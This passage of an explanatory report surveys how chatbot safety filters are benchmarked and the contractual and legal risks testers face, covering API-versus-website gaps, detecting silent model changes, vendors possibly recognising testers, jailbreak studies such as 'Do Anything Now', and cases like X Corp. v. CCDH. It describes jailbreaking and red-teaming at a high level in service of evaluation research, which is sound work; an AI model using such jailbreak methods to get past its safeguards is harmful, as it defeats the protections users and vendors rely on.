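The set-up may also explain part of any difference. Every request began with the same instruction, but the researchers gave it to the API as a system prompt and typed it into the message on the websites. The answers also differed in length, with ChatGPT's almost twice as long on the website as through the API and Gemini's about a third longer through the API.

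A larger study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), supports the more modest claim that the API and the chatbot website differ. The researchers compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They turned off memory and personalisation, opened a fresh browser for each trial and submitted each question to both interfaces within seconds. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and on some benchmarks the systems' ranking depended on the interface. Copying the website's presumed system prompt or changing the API's settings didn't reliably close the gap.

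None of the nine benchmarks tests whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, so the study is only indirect evidence about safety filters. Vendors also don't reveal exactly which model their websites use, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

A ranking made through one interface still holds for the other if every vendor's filter shifts by the same amount. By the human count in the FOCI study, Gemini and ChatGPT did shift equally, each being stricter on the website for a net two statements. By Claude Haiku's count, the net figures were 36 for Gemini and 73 for ChatGPT, a gap large enough to reverse most rankings. Until someone measures these shifts more reliably, a parent choosing a chatbot should rely on tests of the app, such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study of violent scenarios, and a software developer should use tests of the API, such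 as FAR.AI's.

Developers also need to check which company's API the tester used. Microsoft's Azure filters requests to OpenAI's models by default, while Abraham and Bucknall report that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply that filter. Customer settings can also affect results. When Tuzhykov labelled 144 conversations as coming from a helpline, recall on them fell from 92.9% to 87.6%, even though the new release had raised recall overall. Tuteliq warns in its documentation that such labels can make the API's response less urgent.

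There is less evidence on how a user's account or region affects the answers. Lipphardt and colleagues sent every request from one place in California, and Wang and colleagues used one network and one type of subscription per vendor. This makes the comparisons between interfaces fairer, but it doesn't show whether a free user or someone in another country would get the same answers.

### Detecting a change from outside

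A tester can check whether a model has changed by recording how often it gives each possible answer to a prompt, then repeating the measurement later and comparing the two distributions. This is expensive because most prompts get the same answers before and after a small change, so the tester may have to try many of them.

Chauvin and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's response. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but with these few the model alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie.

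Their method begins with very short random prompts, which the tester sends three times each, keeping those that get more than one answer. The tester then picks five of these and samples each 50 times as a baseline. Each later check needs only three one-word answers per prompt, or 15 requests in total. For each prompt, the tester calculates the distance between the old and new answers:

distance = ½ × (sum over all words of |old share − new share|)

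If two words each had a 50% share and the model now always picks one of them, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model will also give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed. But an unchanged model would do this on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, since (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024.

Finding the prompts usually takes fewer than 1,500 requests. Checking every hour then takes about 131,000 very short requests a year, which would cost about $2.20 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. In laboratory tests on models the researchers had deliberately altered, the method had an AUC of 0.90. The best earlier method that also needed only the model's output had an AUC of 0.88, at a cost of $67 a year.

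The researchers also checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Public records from the hosting company Together AI confirm one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for one model to another. The services were all cheap, so the result doesn't show how often flagship models change. The method also doesn't work on every service. In a separate search of 131 services, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78%.

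Resending random, harmless prompts can show that a model has changed, but it can miss changes to the safety filters. If a vendor tightened a separate filter that reacts only to requests about weapons, the answers to these prompts would stay the same. Anyone ranking safety filters should therefore also resend a fixed set of harmful and borderline requests, which can show whether the model's safety has changed.

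Some APIs also return the probabilities of the words that the model considered. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that a one-word prompt and a one-word answer can be enough for these probabilities to reveal a single extra step of training. It is harder to detect a provider secretly sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. Legitimate changes, such as a different temperature or system prompt, tend instead to shift all the answers a little.

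### Could a vendor recognise the tester?

A vendor that recognised a test could apply a stricter filter to it, or send it to a better model than customers get. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to prevent this. The tester compares the API's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model, using queries without any recognisable pattern. The method works only for models the tester can download.

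Vendors can detect some automated testing. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use a script on the chatbots' websites, but it couldn't post their queries, so they entered them all by hand. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid setting off the websites' bot detection. In the Tuteliq audit, the vendor supplied both the access key and the testing software, so it could have identified every test message. The audit included no ordinary customer's account for comparison, so it can't rule out that the vendor handled the test messages differently.

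The evidence shows that vendors could give testers safer answers, but none of these studies found a vendor doing so. A tester could check for this by sending the same requests at the same time from a known research account and several ordinary ones, all with the same settings and subscription. If the research account consistently got more refusals, that would be good evidence of special treatment.

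### Publishing the prompts or keeping them secret

If researchers publish their prompts, anyone can check whether the test was fair, but vendors can block those prompts and criminals can use them. *Do Anything Now* (2023) describes an apparent case of blocking. The researchers collected jailbreaks shared online and tried them on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Jailbreaks from the largest communities worked about equally well on the first two versions but lost their effect on the November one, which refused even to add 1 and 1 when the same jailbreaks were used to ask. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks' wording. Such a safeguard wouldn't necessarily make the model better at recognising harm.

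Repeating an old test with its published attacks may give a different answer because the vendor has since blocked those attacks. Timm and colleagues expected well-known attacks to be less effective for this reason, so they mostly adapted the underlying techniques instead of copying the prompts. They also removed details from their public report, though governments, AI developers and established security researchers can request the full version. Leading AI companies received the full version before publication, which gave them a chance to fix the weaknesses, so an outsider who repeats the test may be testing a repaired product.

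Testers have several ways to make their results easier to check without publishing everything.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private prompts | Vendors can't look them up and block them | Readers can't check whether they are fair |
| Access on request | Other experts can check the test | The tester decides who gets access |
| Dated records of every answer | Others can judge the old answers again | They don't show how the product behaves now |
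| Repeated runs | They separate chance from real changes | They repeat any flaw in the prompts or the judge |
| Fixed model versions | Others can test the same model later | The filter may change, and vendors retire old versions |

Testers who keep their prompts private still have to send them to the vendor to run the test, so a vendor that keeps its logs and recognises the account could find them. Testers should therefore replace some of the prompts regularly.

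Dated records are probably the most useful remedy, because they remain valuable after the product has changed or disappeared. Lipphardt and colleagues published all their statements, answers and verdicts, so readers can see how much the judges disagreed. Tuzhykov offers the test messages on request but withholds the result for each message, because Tuteliq treats its API's responses as confidential. Other researchers can rerun the test, but they can't check the original decisions one by one. For rankings that add new models over time, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed control set at each addition. If its scores have changed, the testers should rescore all the earlier models too.

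How many times a test should be repeated depends on the temperature. For one of Larsen's models, a single answer at temperature zero agreed with the combined verdict of many runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen recommends three answers per prompt at low temperatures and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

Fixed versions would be more useful if testers could verify that they had not changed. Abraham and Bucknall found that this is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that it is identical. The large AI companies offer nothing equivalent, and they eventually withdraw old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, although Amazon's cloud service listed it until September.

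A tester can get some benefits of both openness and secrecy by randomly dividing the prompts in two, publishing one half and keeping the other private. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of each half at first, and a year later blocks 95% of the published half and 82% of the private half. The vendor has probably blocked the published prompts specifically, so the private half gives a better estimate of how much the filter has improved. If the prompts would give real help to an attacker, publishing even half may be too risky, and providing access on request is safer.

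## What vendors' contracts let a tester do and publish

Anyone who opens a chatbot account or buys API access agrees to a contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban users from attacking their safeguards without permission, so many of the tests that produce rankings would breach at least one contract without it. The three companies' consumer terms don't specifically ban publishing the results. A tester who breaks the rules will probably lose an account at worst, and a lawsuit is much less likely.

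*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025, and found that they varied substantially in how strict and how specific they were. Several of these documents have changed since.

### The bans and their exceptions

The table below summarises OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Usage Policy*, and the United States version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026). The date for Anthropic's usage policy comes from *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

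| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 20 November 2026 (usage policies), 1 January 2026 (consumer terms) | 12 November 2026 (usage policy), 8 October 2025 (consumer terms) | 30 July 2026 |
| Attacking safeguards | Bans "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" | Bans intentionally bypassing guardrails, for example by jailbreaking | Bans jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting" |
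| Exceptions | Case-by-case approval | Prior authorisation | Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes |
| Automated use of the chatbot | Bans automatic extraction of answers | Requires an API key or explicit permission | Bans automated access that the site's machine-readable instructions forbid |
| Publishing benchmark results | No specific restriction | No specific restriction, but a broad clause on reputational harm | No specific restriction |
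| Suspending an account | For a breach | On suspicion of a breach | For a material or repeated breach |

OpenAI's ban is the broadest, because "unsolicited safety testing" could include a test that sends only plain requests. That phrase already appeared in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, so the ban isn't a reaction to this year's leaderboards.

The current policy also allows customers to use OpenAI's models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". That permission appears among the rules about training rival models, so it probably doesn't override the ban on safety testing. The policy clearly permits a benchmark of coding ability and prohibits a set of jailbreaks, but it is less clear which rule covers a test of excessive refusal that sends only harmless requests.

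Anthropic's ban covers bypassing guardrails "by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", so a harmful request might breach it even without a jailbreak. The policy also applies to researchers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, because it covers customers of cloud providers and resellers.

Testers who reach models through an intermediary can be bound by its rules as well as the vendor's. One intermediary is OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface. Its *Red Teaming* warns that unapproved red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) can get a customer banned by a model's provider or from the whole platform.

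The contractual risk depends on the test's design. Sending labelled hate speech to a moderation API carries the least risk, because customers buy the service to classify such text. Posing as a teenager is riskier because it usually involves giving false details, and so is jailbreaking, which the vendors prohibit.

### From database licences to cloud filters

Contracts that restrict published comparisons are much older than chatbots. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then banned customers from publishing benchmark results without its approval, and other database companies copied the ban. This kind of contract term is now called a DeWitt clause.

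Cloud companies later adopted a milder version. By 2025, Amazon's cloud terms allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they disclosed everything needed to replicate the test and let Amazon test the customers' products and publish the results. The terms covered Amazon's cloud services in general, including Bedrock, through which Amazon sells access to language models and guardrails.

The replication condition makes sense for a test of database speed but is awkward for a test of safety filters, because the tester would have to publish any reliable jailbreak along with the score and couldn't keep the test prompts private.

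The second condition has almost no effect on a university, which has no product for Amazon to test. It matters more to security companies such as Cisco and F5, which would have to let Amazon test theirs.

OpenAI's contracts do not appear to restrict the publication of benchmark results. There is no such restriction in its *Service terms* (2026) or in the May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement*, the contract for API and business customers. The agreement does have a "No Publicity" clause, which bars each side from putting the other's name on its website without written permission. The clause also mentions logos and marketing materials, so the more natural reading is that it bans advertising the business relationship. Read literally, though, it would stop an API customer from publishing any ranking that names OpenAI.

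OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which is undated and still refers to GPT-3, says that the company welcomes research publications about its API. It adds that OpenAI may take "appropriate actions" when a publication concerns security or misuse. The May 2025 agreement takes priority if it conflicts with the policy, so the policy doesn't fully protect a tester.

Anthropic's consumer terms ban any use of the service that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". A ranking that puts Claude last could fit that description, though Anthropic might never use the clause this way. Testers who use the API have a different contract.

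### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a research group without permission from any vendor wants to rank three chatbots by how they respond to a 14-year-old who asks about weapons. The table shows which steps could breach each vendor's terms.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register as a fictional 14-year-old | Breach: account details must be accurate | Breach: details must be correct, and users must be at least 18 | Probable breach: no fake accounts |
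| Send the messages with a script | Probable breach | Breach | Depends on the site's instructions to automated visitors |
| Make plain requests for harmful content | Probable breach | Possible breach | Possible breach |
| Try jailbreaks | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Open a new account after a ban | Possible breach | Breach | Possible breach |
| Publish the ranking | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, apart from the clause on reputational harm | Probably allowed |
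| Give the answers to a rival developer for training | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The group could avoid the first two problems by using the API, but then it wouldn't be testing the product that teenagers use. It could also type every message by hand, as Lipphardt and colleagues did.

Testers may use several accounts to keep scenarios separate or to check for special treatment. This is good experimental practice, but it can make a breach of Anthropic's policy worse, because the company bans using multiple accounts to send "identical or similar inputs" that otherwise violate the policy.

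The restriction in the last row could affect even groups that never intend to build a chatbot. OpenAI's November 2026 rules ban customers from using its models' answers to supply training material for competing models. The ban explicitly covers answers collected during an evaluation, and it also covers scores and labels. If the group gave Google a file of ChatGPT's answers marked "safe" or "unsafe", and Google trained Gemini on them, the group could be in breach. The group should be able to share Gemini's own failures with Google so that Google can fix them, but it would need to keep them separate from the ChatGPT data.

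Contracts also govern what the vendor may do with testers' prompts. Consumers can opt out of Anthropic training on their conversations, but the opt-out doesn't cover those flagged for safety review, which Anthropic may use to improve its detection of harmful content. A private set of harmful prompts is very likely to be flagged. If testers reuse those prompts next year, Claude may do better partly because Anthropic has trained on them. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protected business customers more, barring the company from using their content to improve its services unless they explicitly agreed.

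Quoting the chatbots' answers is less of a problem. OpenAI gives users whatever rights it has in the answers they receive. Anthropic does so only if the user has complied with its terms, so a tester who broke them to get an answer might not own it. This may not matter much in practice, since Anthropic leaves open whether it has any rights in the answers.

### Losing an account

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, explains that a company can enforce its usage policy by closing accounts or taking legal action. Closing an account is far easier because the company doesn't have to prove anything in court. The Anthropic API terms quoted by ConductAtlas let the company suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking certain rules.

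Google promises to give users notice before acting against their accounts, and a chance to fix the problem, when reasonably possible. Both Google and OpenAI let users appeal. But Google also reserves the right to delete a user's whole Google Account, so a researcher who tests Gemini from a personal account could lose email and stored documents as well as access to the chatbot.

Vendors do suspend testers' accounts, though little about this is public. When the Government Accountability Office tested four chatbots, its investigators posed as people planning an attack, and their prompts triggered safeguards that included account suspension. The public would want a vendor to suspend someone who appeared to be planning an attack.

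Midjourney's bans of the film artist Reid Southen are a clearer case of a company suspending a critic. In a January 2024 article for IEEE Spectrum, Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus described getting Midjourney's image generator to produce near-copies of film frames. Midjourney banned Southen after the first results appeared, and again after Southen opened a new account and reported more. The tests concerned copyright, but a tester who publishes embarrassing results about a safety filter could face the same treatment.

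Another frequently cited case is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that Anthropic punishes safety testing. *Anthropic ToS Changes 2025*, a blog's timeline, reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API in August 2025 because of benchmarking and safety testing. But Wired reported at the time that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's staff using its coding tools, and that it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

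### The rarer risk of a lawsuit

A vendor could sue for breach of contract, apart from any claim under computer-misuse law. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement sends most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge, but OpenAI can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse". According to ConductAtlas, a revised agreement took effect in January 2026, so current customers would need to check that version.

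The May 2025 agreement normally limits a customer's total liability to the amount the customer paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, so a group that had spent $5,000 on prompts would owe at most $5,000. Within that limit, OpenAI could claim lost profits if the group had bypassed OpenAI's safety measures, but not for most other breaches.

However, the limit doesn't apply to "willful misconduct", and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate attack on its filter qualifies. It also doesn't apply if someone else sues OpenAI over the group's prohibited use, in which case the group would have to cover OpenAI's costs.

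As written, Anthropic's consumer terms expose individuals to more liability than OpenAI's or Google's. Users agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal fees from any "breach or alleged breach". OpenAI and Google impose similar duties only on businesses and organisations, and only for claims brought by third parties.

### Tests that nobody runs

The threat of a ban can discourage research even if companies rarely carry it out, which is usually called a chilling effect. Longpre and colleagues argue that vendors' terms and enforcement have this effect on good-faith safety research, because some researchers fear suspension or legal action for doing the work or publishing it.

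The argument is plausible, but it rests largely on the researchers' own experience and on company policies. It doesn't show how many tests people have abandoned or which vendors would have ranked differently. Researchers still steadily publish attacks and leaderboards, which suggests that the deterrent effect is far from complete, but this published work leaves out the abandoned tests.

These contracts probably don't affect all testers equally. An established security firm that already works with the vendors can ask a contact for permission and hire a lawyer if something goes wrong. A doctoral student with one account may choose a safer topic, or test downloadable models, which the vendor can't switch off. If so, the published rankings will come disproportionately from firms with commercial ties to the companies they rank.

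Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

### Testing with the vendor's permission

Vendors do offer some authorised routes, but most of them suit a search for flaws in one product better than a comparison of several.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program subsidises use of the API, and its priorities include misuse and resistance to adversarial inputs. The company's description of the program doesn't mention an exemption from the ban on safety testing. OpenAI can grant exemptions separately, after considering who the tester is and what precautions they will take. Each exemption covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so permission for one study doesn't extend to the next.

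Anthropic runs verification programmes for people who work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approved users may get "adjusted safeguards", which help with their ordinary work but would skew a ranking. If a tester ran Claude with relaxed filters and Gemini with the standard ones, Claude would look less safe than it is for the public. A tester in such a programme needs a separate, standard account for comparisons.

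Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, can restrict publication more than the ordinary terms do. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biological safeguards, but a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers and findings. A participant couldn't have used those results in a public comparison with Claude or Gemini. Bounties also produce poor data for ranking companies' filters, because participants stop when they find a flaw and usually don't report how many attempts failed.

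Google's terms exempt testing within its own safety and bug-testing programmes. This exemption is useful only if a programme covers the kind of failure the tester wants to measure and allows them to publish the results.

### Telling a tester from an attacker

Vendors have good reason to impose these restrictions, because a tester and an attacker can send identical messages. Google says in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to get around its protections. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects someone who may be planning violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate designed the fictional boys in its study to look like people who may be planning violence.

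A vendor can't simply exempt anyone who appears to be a researcher. Suppose 1,000 accounts attack a filter, 20 of them belong to genuine researchers, and the vendor's check correctly classifies 90% of each group. The vendor would exempt 18 researchers, but also 98 of the other 980 accounts. About 84% of the exempted accounts would belong to people who weren't researchers, and some of those people would be dangerous.

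If a vendor asks testers to apply in advance, it can check their identity and employer, which largely solves the problem of having to guess from the messages who is a genuine tester. But the vendor then also knows that a test is coming and can choose who runs it. It could refuse permission to a group that had embarrassed it before.

The bans are also unlikely to deter serious criminals, who have no reason to respect terms of service. They are useful to a vendor mainly because they justify closing a suspicious account quickly. A vendor could keep that power and still agree to restore the account, and not to sue, once the tester shows that the work was genuine. Longpre and colleagues want companies to adopt a safe harbour based on this idea.

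Covert tests would need an additional arrangement, because their value depends on the vendor not recognising the tester. A research group could register its accounts and plan with a university or government institute before starting, without telling the vendor. If the vendor suspended an account, the institute could confirm that it belonged to a planned study.

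## Legal claims against testers, and the protections on offer

A vendor that objects to a published comparison can close the tester's account or sue, and a prosecutor could bring charges over a few kinds of test. In the United States, sending prompts from an ordinary account probably isn't a computer crime, even if the prompts break the vendor's terms. A claim for breach of contract is easier to bring, but a vendor would struggle to recover large damages that way. No court appears to have decided a case against someone who jailbroke a chatbot to measure its safety filter, so the closest precedents concern databases, job sites and social media.

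The main exception is material that is illegal to produce, chiefly images of child sexual abuse. Generating such images can be a crime even in a test. The UK has just legislated for a defence, but it covers only testers whom the government authorises.

### Prompts and computer-misuse law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A company can also sue under the Act, usually only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

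The Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that the search didn't violate the Act, because people exceed their authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted ones for a forbidden purpose.

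A chatbot's customers have permission to send prompts and read the answers. A jailbreak makes the model write something the vendor doesn't want it to write, but it doesn't open a file the customer isn't allowed to see. A prompt that extracted another customer's messages would look much more like entering an off-limits area.

A vendor could reply that its safety filter is a locked gate. The filter is technical, so it would not matter that the Court left open whether a gate must be technical or can be a rule in a contract. The better answer is probably that the filter controls what the model writes, not which stored information a customer can reach, but that argument is untested.

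In 2024 OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts to make it reproduce articles. OpenAI made the accusation in its defence to the newspaper's copyright suit, not as a claim under the Act.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to covert testing. Researchers wanted to register fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to check for discrimination, but the sites' terms banned false information. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. The same reasoning would protect someone who registers with a chatbot as a fictional 13-year-old, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

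The risk is greater for a tester who returns after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter. The company had also worked around a technical block. A tester is in a similar position if they open a new account after the vendor has closed their first one and told them to stay away.

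Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, or for conduct that breaks only a website's terms. But the policy defines such research in terms of security flaws, which may not include a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

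The table compares the US position with those of the UK and the EU.

| | Main law | Settled | Untested for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose isn't enough | Whether a safety filter is a "gate" |
| UK | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Knowingly gaining unauthorised access to programs or data is a crime, even if it does no damage | Whether breaking a chatbot's terms makes access unauthorised |
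| EU | Directive 2013/40 and national laws | Member states must criminalise serious cases of intentional access that infringes a security measure | Whether a refusal is a "security measure" |

The preamble to the EU directive adds that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. National laws still differ. Portugal added an exemption for good-faith security research in 2025. The British Act has no such defence, but ministers said in December 2025 that they were considering one.

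### Is a filter a digital lock?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. To use it against a tester, a vendor would have to show that its filter controls access to such a work and that the tester got past the filter without the copyright owner's permission.

The circumvention claim looks weak. The most obvious copyrighted work involved is the model's software, which a jailbreak doesn't let the tester read or copy, and text written entirely by a machine generally has no copyright in the US. The claim would still worry a small research group, because a successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a court counted 1,000 successful jailbreaks separately, the total would be between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

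Every three years, the US government considers temporary exemptions from the ban. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused one for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) requires supporters to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that they meet the conditions for an exemption.

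The Office accepted that the research was important. The supporters failed mainly because the Office concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption wouldn't stop a vendor from closing an account. The refusal doesn't imply that jailbreaking is illegal, and its reasoning slightly helps testers because it suggests that the copyright ban isn't their main obstacle.

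The U.S. Copyright Office has begun a new proceeding. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due in August 2026, and in October the Office grouped the new proposals into ten classes. It is unclear from the Office's overview whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Any exemption would apply from October 2027 to October 2030.

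The Office also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs further evidence. The exemption for good-faith security research is therefore likely to continue. It could help a researcher checking whether data can be stolen from an AI product, but it doesn't clearly cover a study of biased or harmful answers.

EU and UK copyright rules on protected software mainly target people who supply tools for circumventing the protection. A tester who only sends prompts probably faces less legal risk under these rules, though courts have not yet applied them to a safety filter.

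### X's contract claim against a critic

A vendor that sues for breach of contract generally has to prove that there was a contract, that the vendor kept its side of it, that the tester broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. The first three are often easy to prove against someone who has used jailbreaks. The loss is harder to prove because API customers pay for their prompts. A bad ranking might cost the vendor far more in lost customers, but this harm comes from what the tester published, not from the prompts.

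*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* is the leading case on that distinction. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the centre (CCDH) in 2023 over reports about hate speech and disinformation on the network. It alleged that CCDH had broken X's terms by "scraping" posts (collecting them automatically) and had used another organisation's login to reach X's data through Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X Corp. claimed that the reports had driven advertisers away, costing it tens of millions of dollars. It sued for breach of contract and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, among other claims, but not for defamation.

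CCDH argued that X was trying to punish it for criticism. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and other civil liberties groups supported CCDH. They argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover damages that stem solely from harm to their reputation, according to the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

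Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted compensation for the effect of the reports without having to prove them false, as a defamation case would require. The computer-misuse claim failed because X hadn't identified the kind of technological loss that the Act covers.

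X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that at the hearing one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court appears not to have ruled yet, and judges' questions don't always predict their decisions. If the court agrees with Breyer, testers in the western US will have a strong defense against a vendor that seeks damages for a truthful ranking.

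Even then, a vendor could seek its direct costs or an order to stop the tester from using its service. A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim is weak, as it did in LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that sold analyses of public profiles. The Ninth Circuit twice doubted that hiQ had broken the computer-misuse law by scraping public pages, but a trial court ruled in 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms through scraping and fake accounts. hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. A non-profit that publishes a safety ranking has a better free-speech argument than hiQ did, but it may have used the same methods.

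The legal costs alone could ruin a small group. California and many other states let defendants ask for early dismissal of suits that target speech on public issues and recover their legal fees if they win. A 2024 EU directive requires similar early dismissal of clearly unfounded claims, but only in cross-border cases. The UK's 2023 equivalent applies only to speech about economic crime, so it wouldn't help most people who test chatbots.

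### When a published score is wrong

A vendor that thinks a ranking is false can sue for disparagement of its product. US law generally requires a false statement of fact, a financial loss, and proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. It is harder to sue over "This is the chatbot we'd trust least", which is closer to an opinion, than over a statement of fact such as "The filter missed 40 of 100 requests".

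In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), Bose sued over a review of its loudspeakers, which said that the sound of instruments tended to wander "about the room". In the tests, the sound had moved along the wall between the speakers. The Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union, which published the review, because Bose hadn't shown that the publisher knew the wording was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A slip like the one in FAR.AI's announcement, which wrongly implied that one $58 attack worked in every domain, would probably not meet that standard.

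A tester who changes the method to get a particular result faces more legal risk. Suzuki sued the same publisher over a 1988 test in which its Samurai tipped up. The car had stayed upright in earlier runs, before the testers changed the course. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2002 that a jury could find that they had rigged the test, and the two sides settled in 2004. A researcher who improvises when testing chatbots should therefore record in the report how many attempts each one received. If the report didn't mention that one chatbot got 50 attempts and its rivals got five, a vendor could present the omission as evidence of bad faith.

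X made a similar argument against Media Matters, a US group that monitors conservative media. The group had published screenshots of big brands' ads beside neo-Nazi posts. X alleged that Media Matters had produced these pairings by choosing which accounts to follow and refreshing the page repeatedly, and that ordinary users would hardly ever see them. A chatbot vendor could object on the same grounds to a test that uses a long scripted conversation. Testers are safest when they describe their method fully and avoid implying that a rare failure is common.

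The dispute also shows why it matters where a company sues. X sued Media Matters in Ireland as well as the US. The Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking the Irish case because Media Matters had waited too long to request the order (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). In Ireland, a defendant who argues that a statement is true generally has to prove it, whereas in the US the company suing would normally have to prove it false.

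In England, a company can't sue for defamation unless the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Publishers also have a defence if they reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest, and peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals have some extra protection. US courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment that falls short of American free-speech standards, but that does little to protect a tester who has an office or savings in Europe.

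### What happened to antivirus testers

Antivirus and firewall vendors fought over comparative tests long before AI vendors did. Network Associates, the maker of McAfee VirusScan, had a DeWitt clause that covered reviews as well as benchmark results. It invoked the clause against a magazine that had published an unfavourable comparison of firewalls. New York's attorney general sued, and in January 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the clause.

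The court found the clause deceptive because it presented the ban as part of the product's "rules and regulations", which might make customers think that a law required it. The court did not rule that every contractual ban on publishing test results is invalid.

The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. An individual with an ordinary chatbot account could probably use it to challenge a clause that restricts criticism. The Act doesn't clearly protect a university or security firm that signs up as an organisation, and it doesn't permit jailbreaking.

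In February 2017, NSS Labs, a Texas company that tested security products, was about to publish a comparison of software that protects individual computers. One of the vendors, CrowdStrike, had previously paid NSS for private tests and disputed its methods. When NSS obtained CrowdStrike's product through a third party for the public comparison, CrowdStrike sued and asked a Delaware court to stop the publication. The judge refused, and NSS published the comparison.

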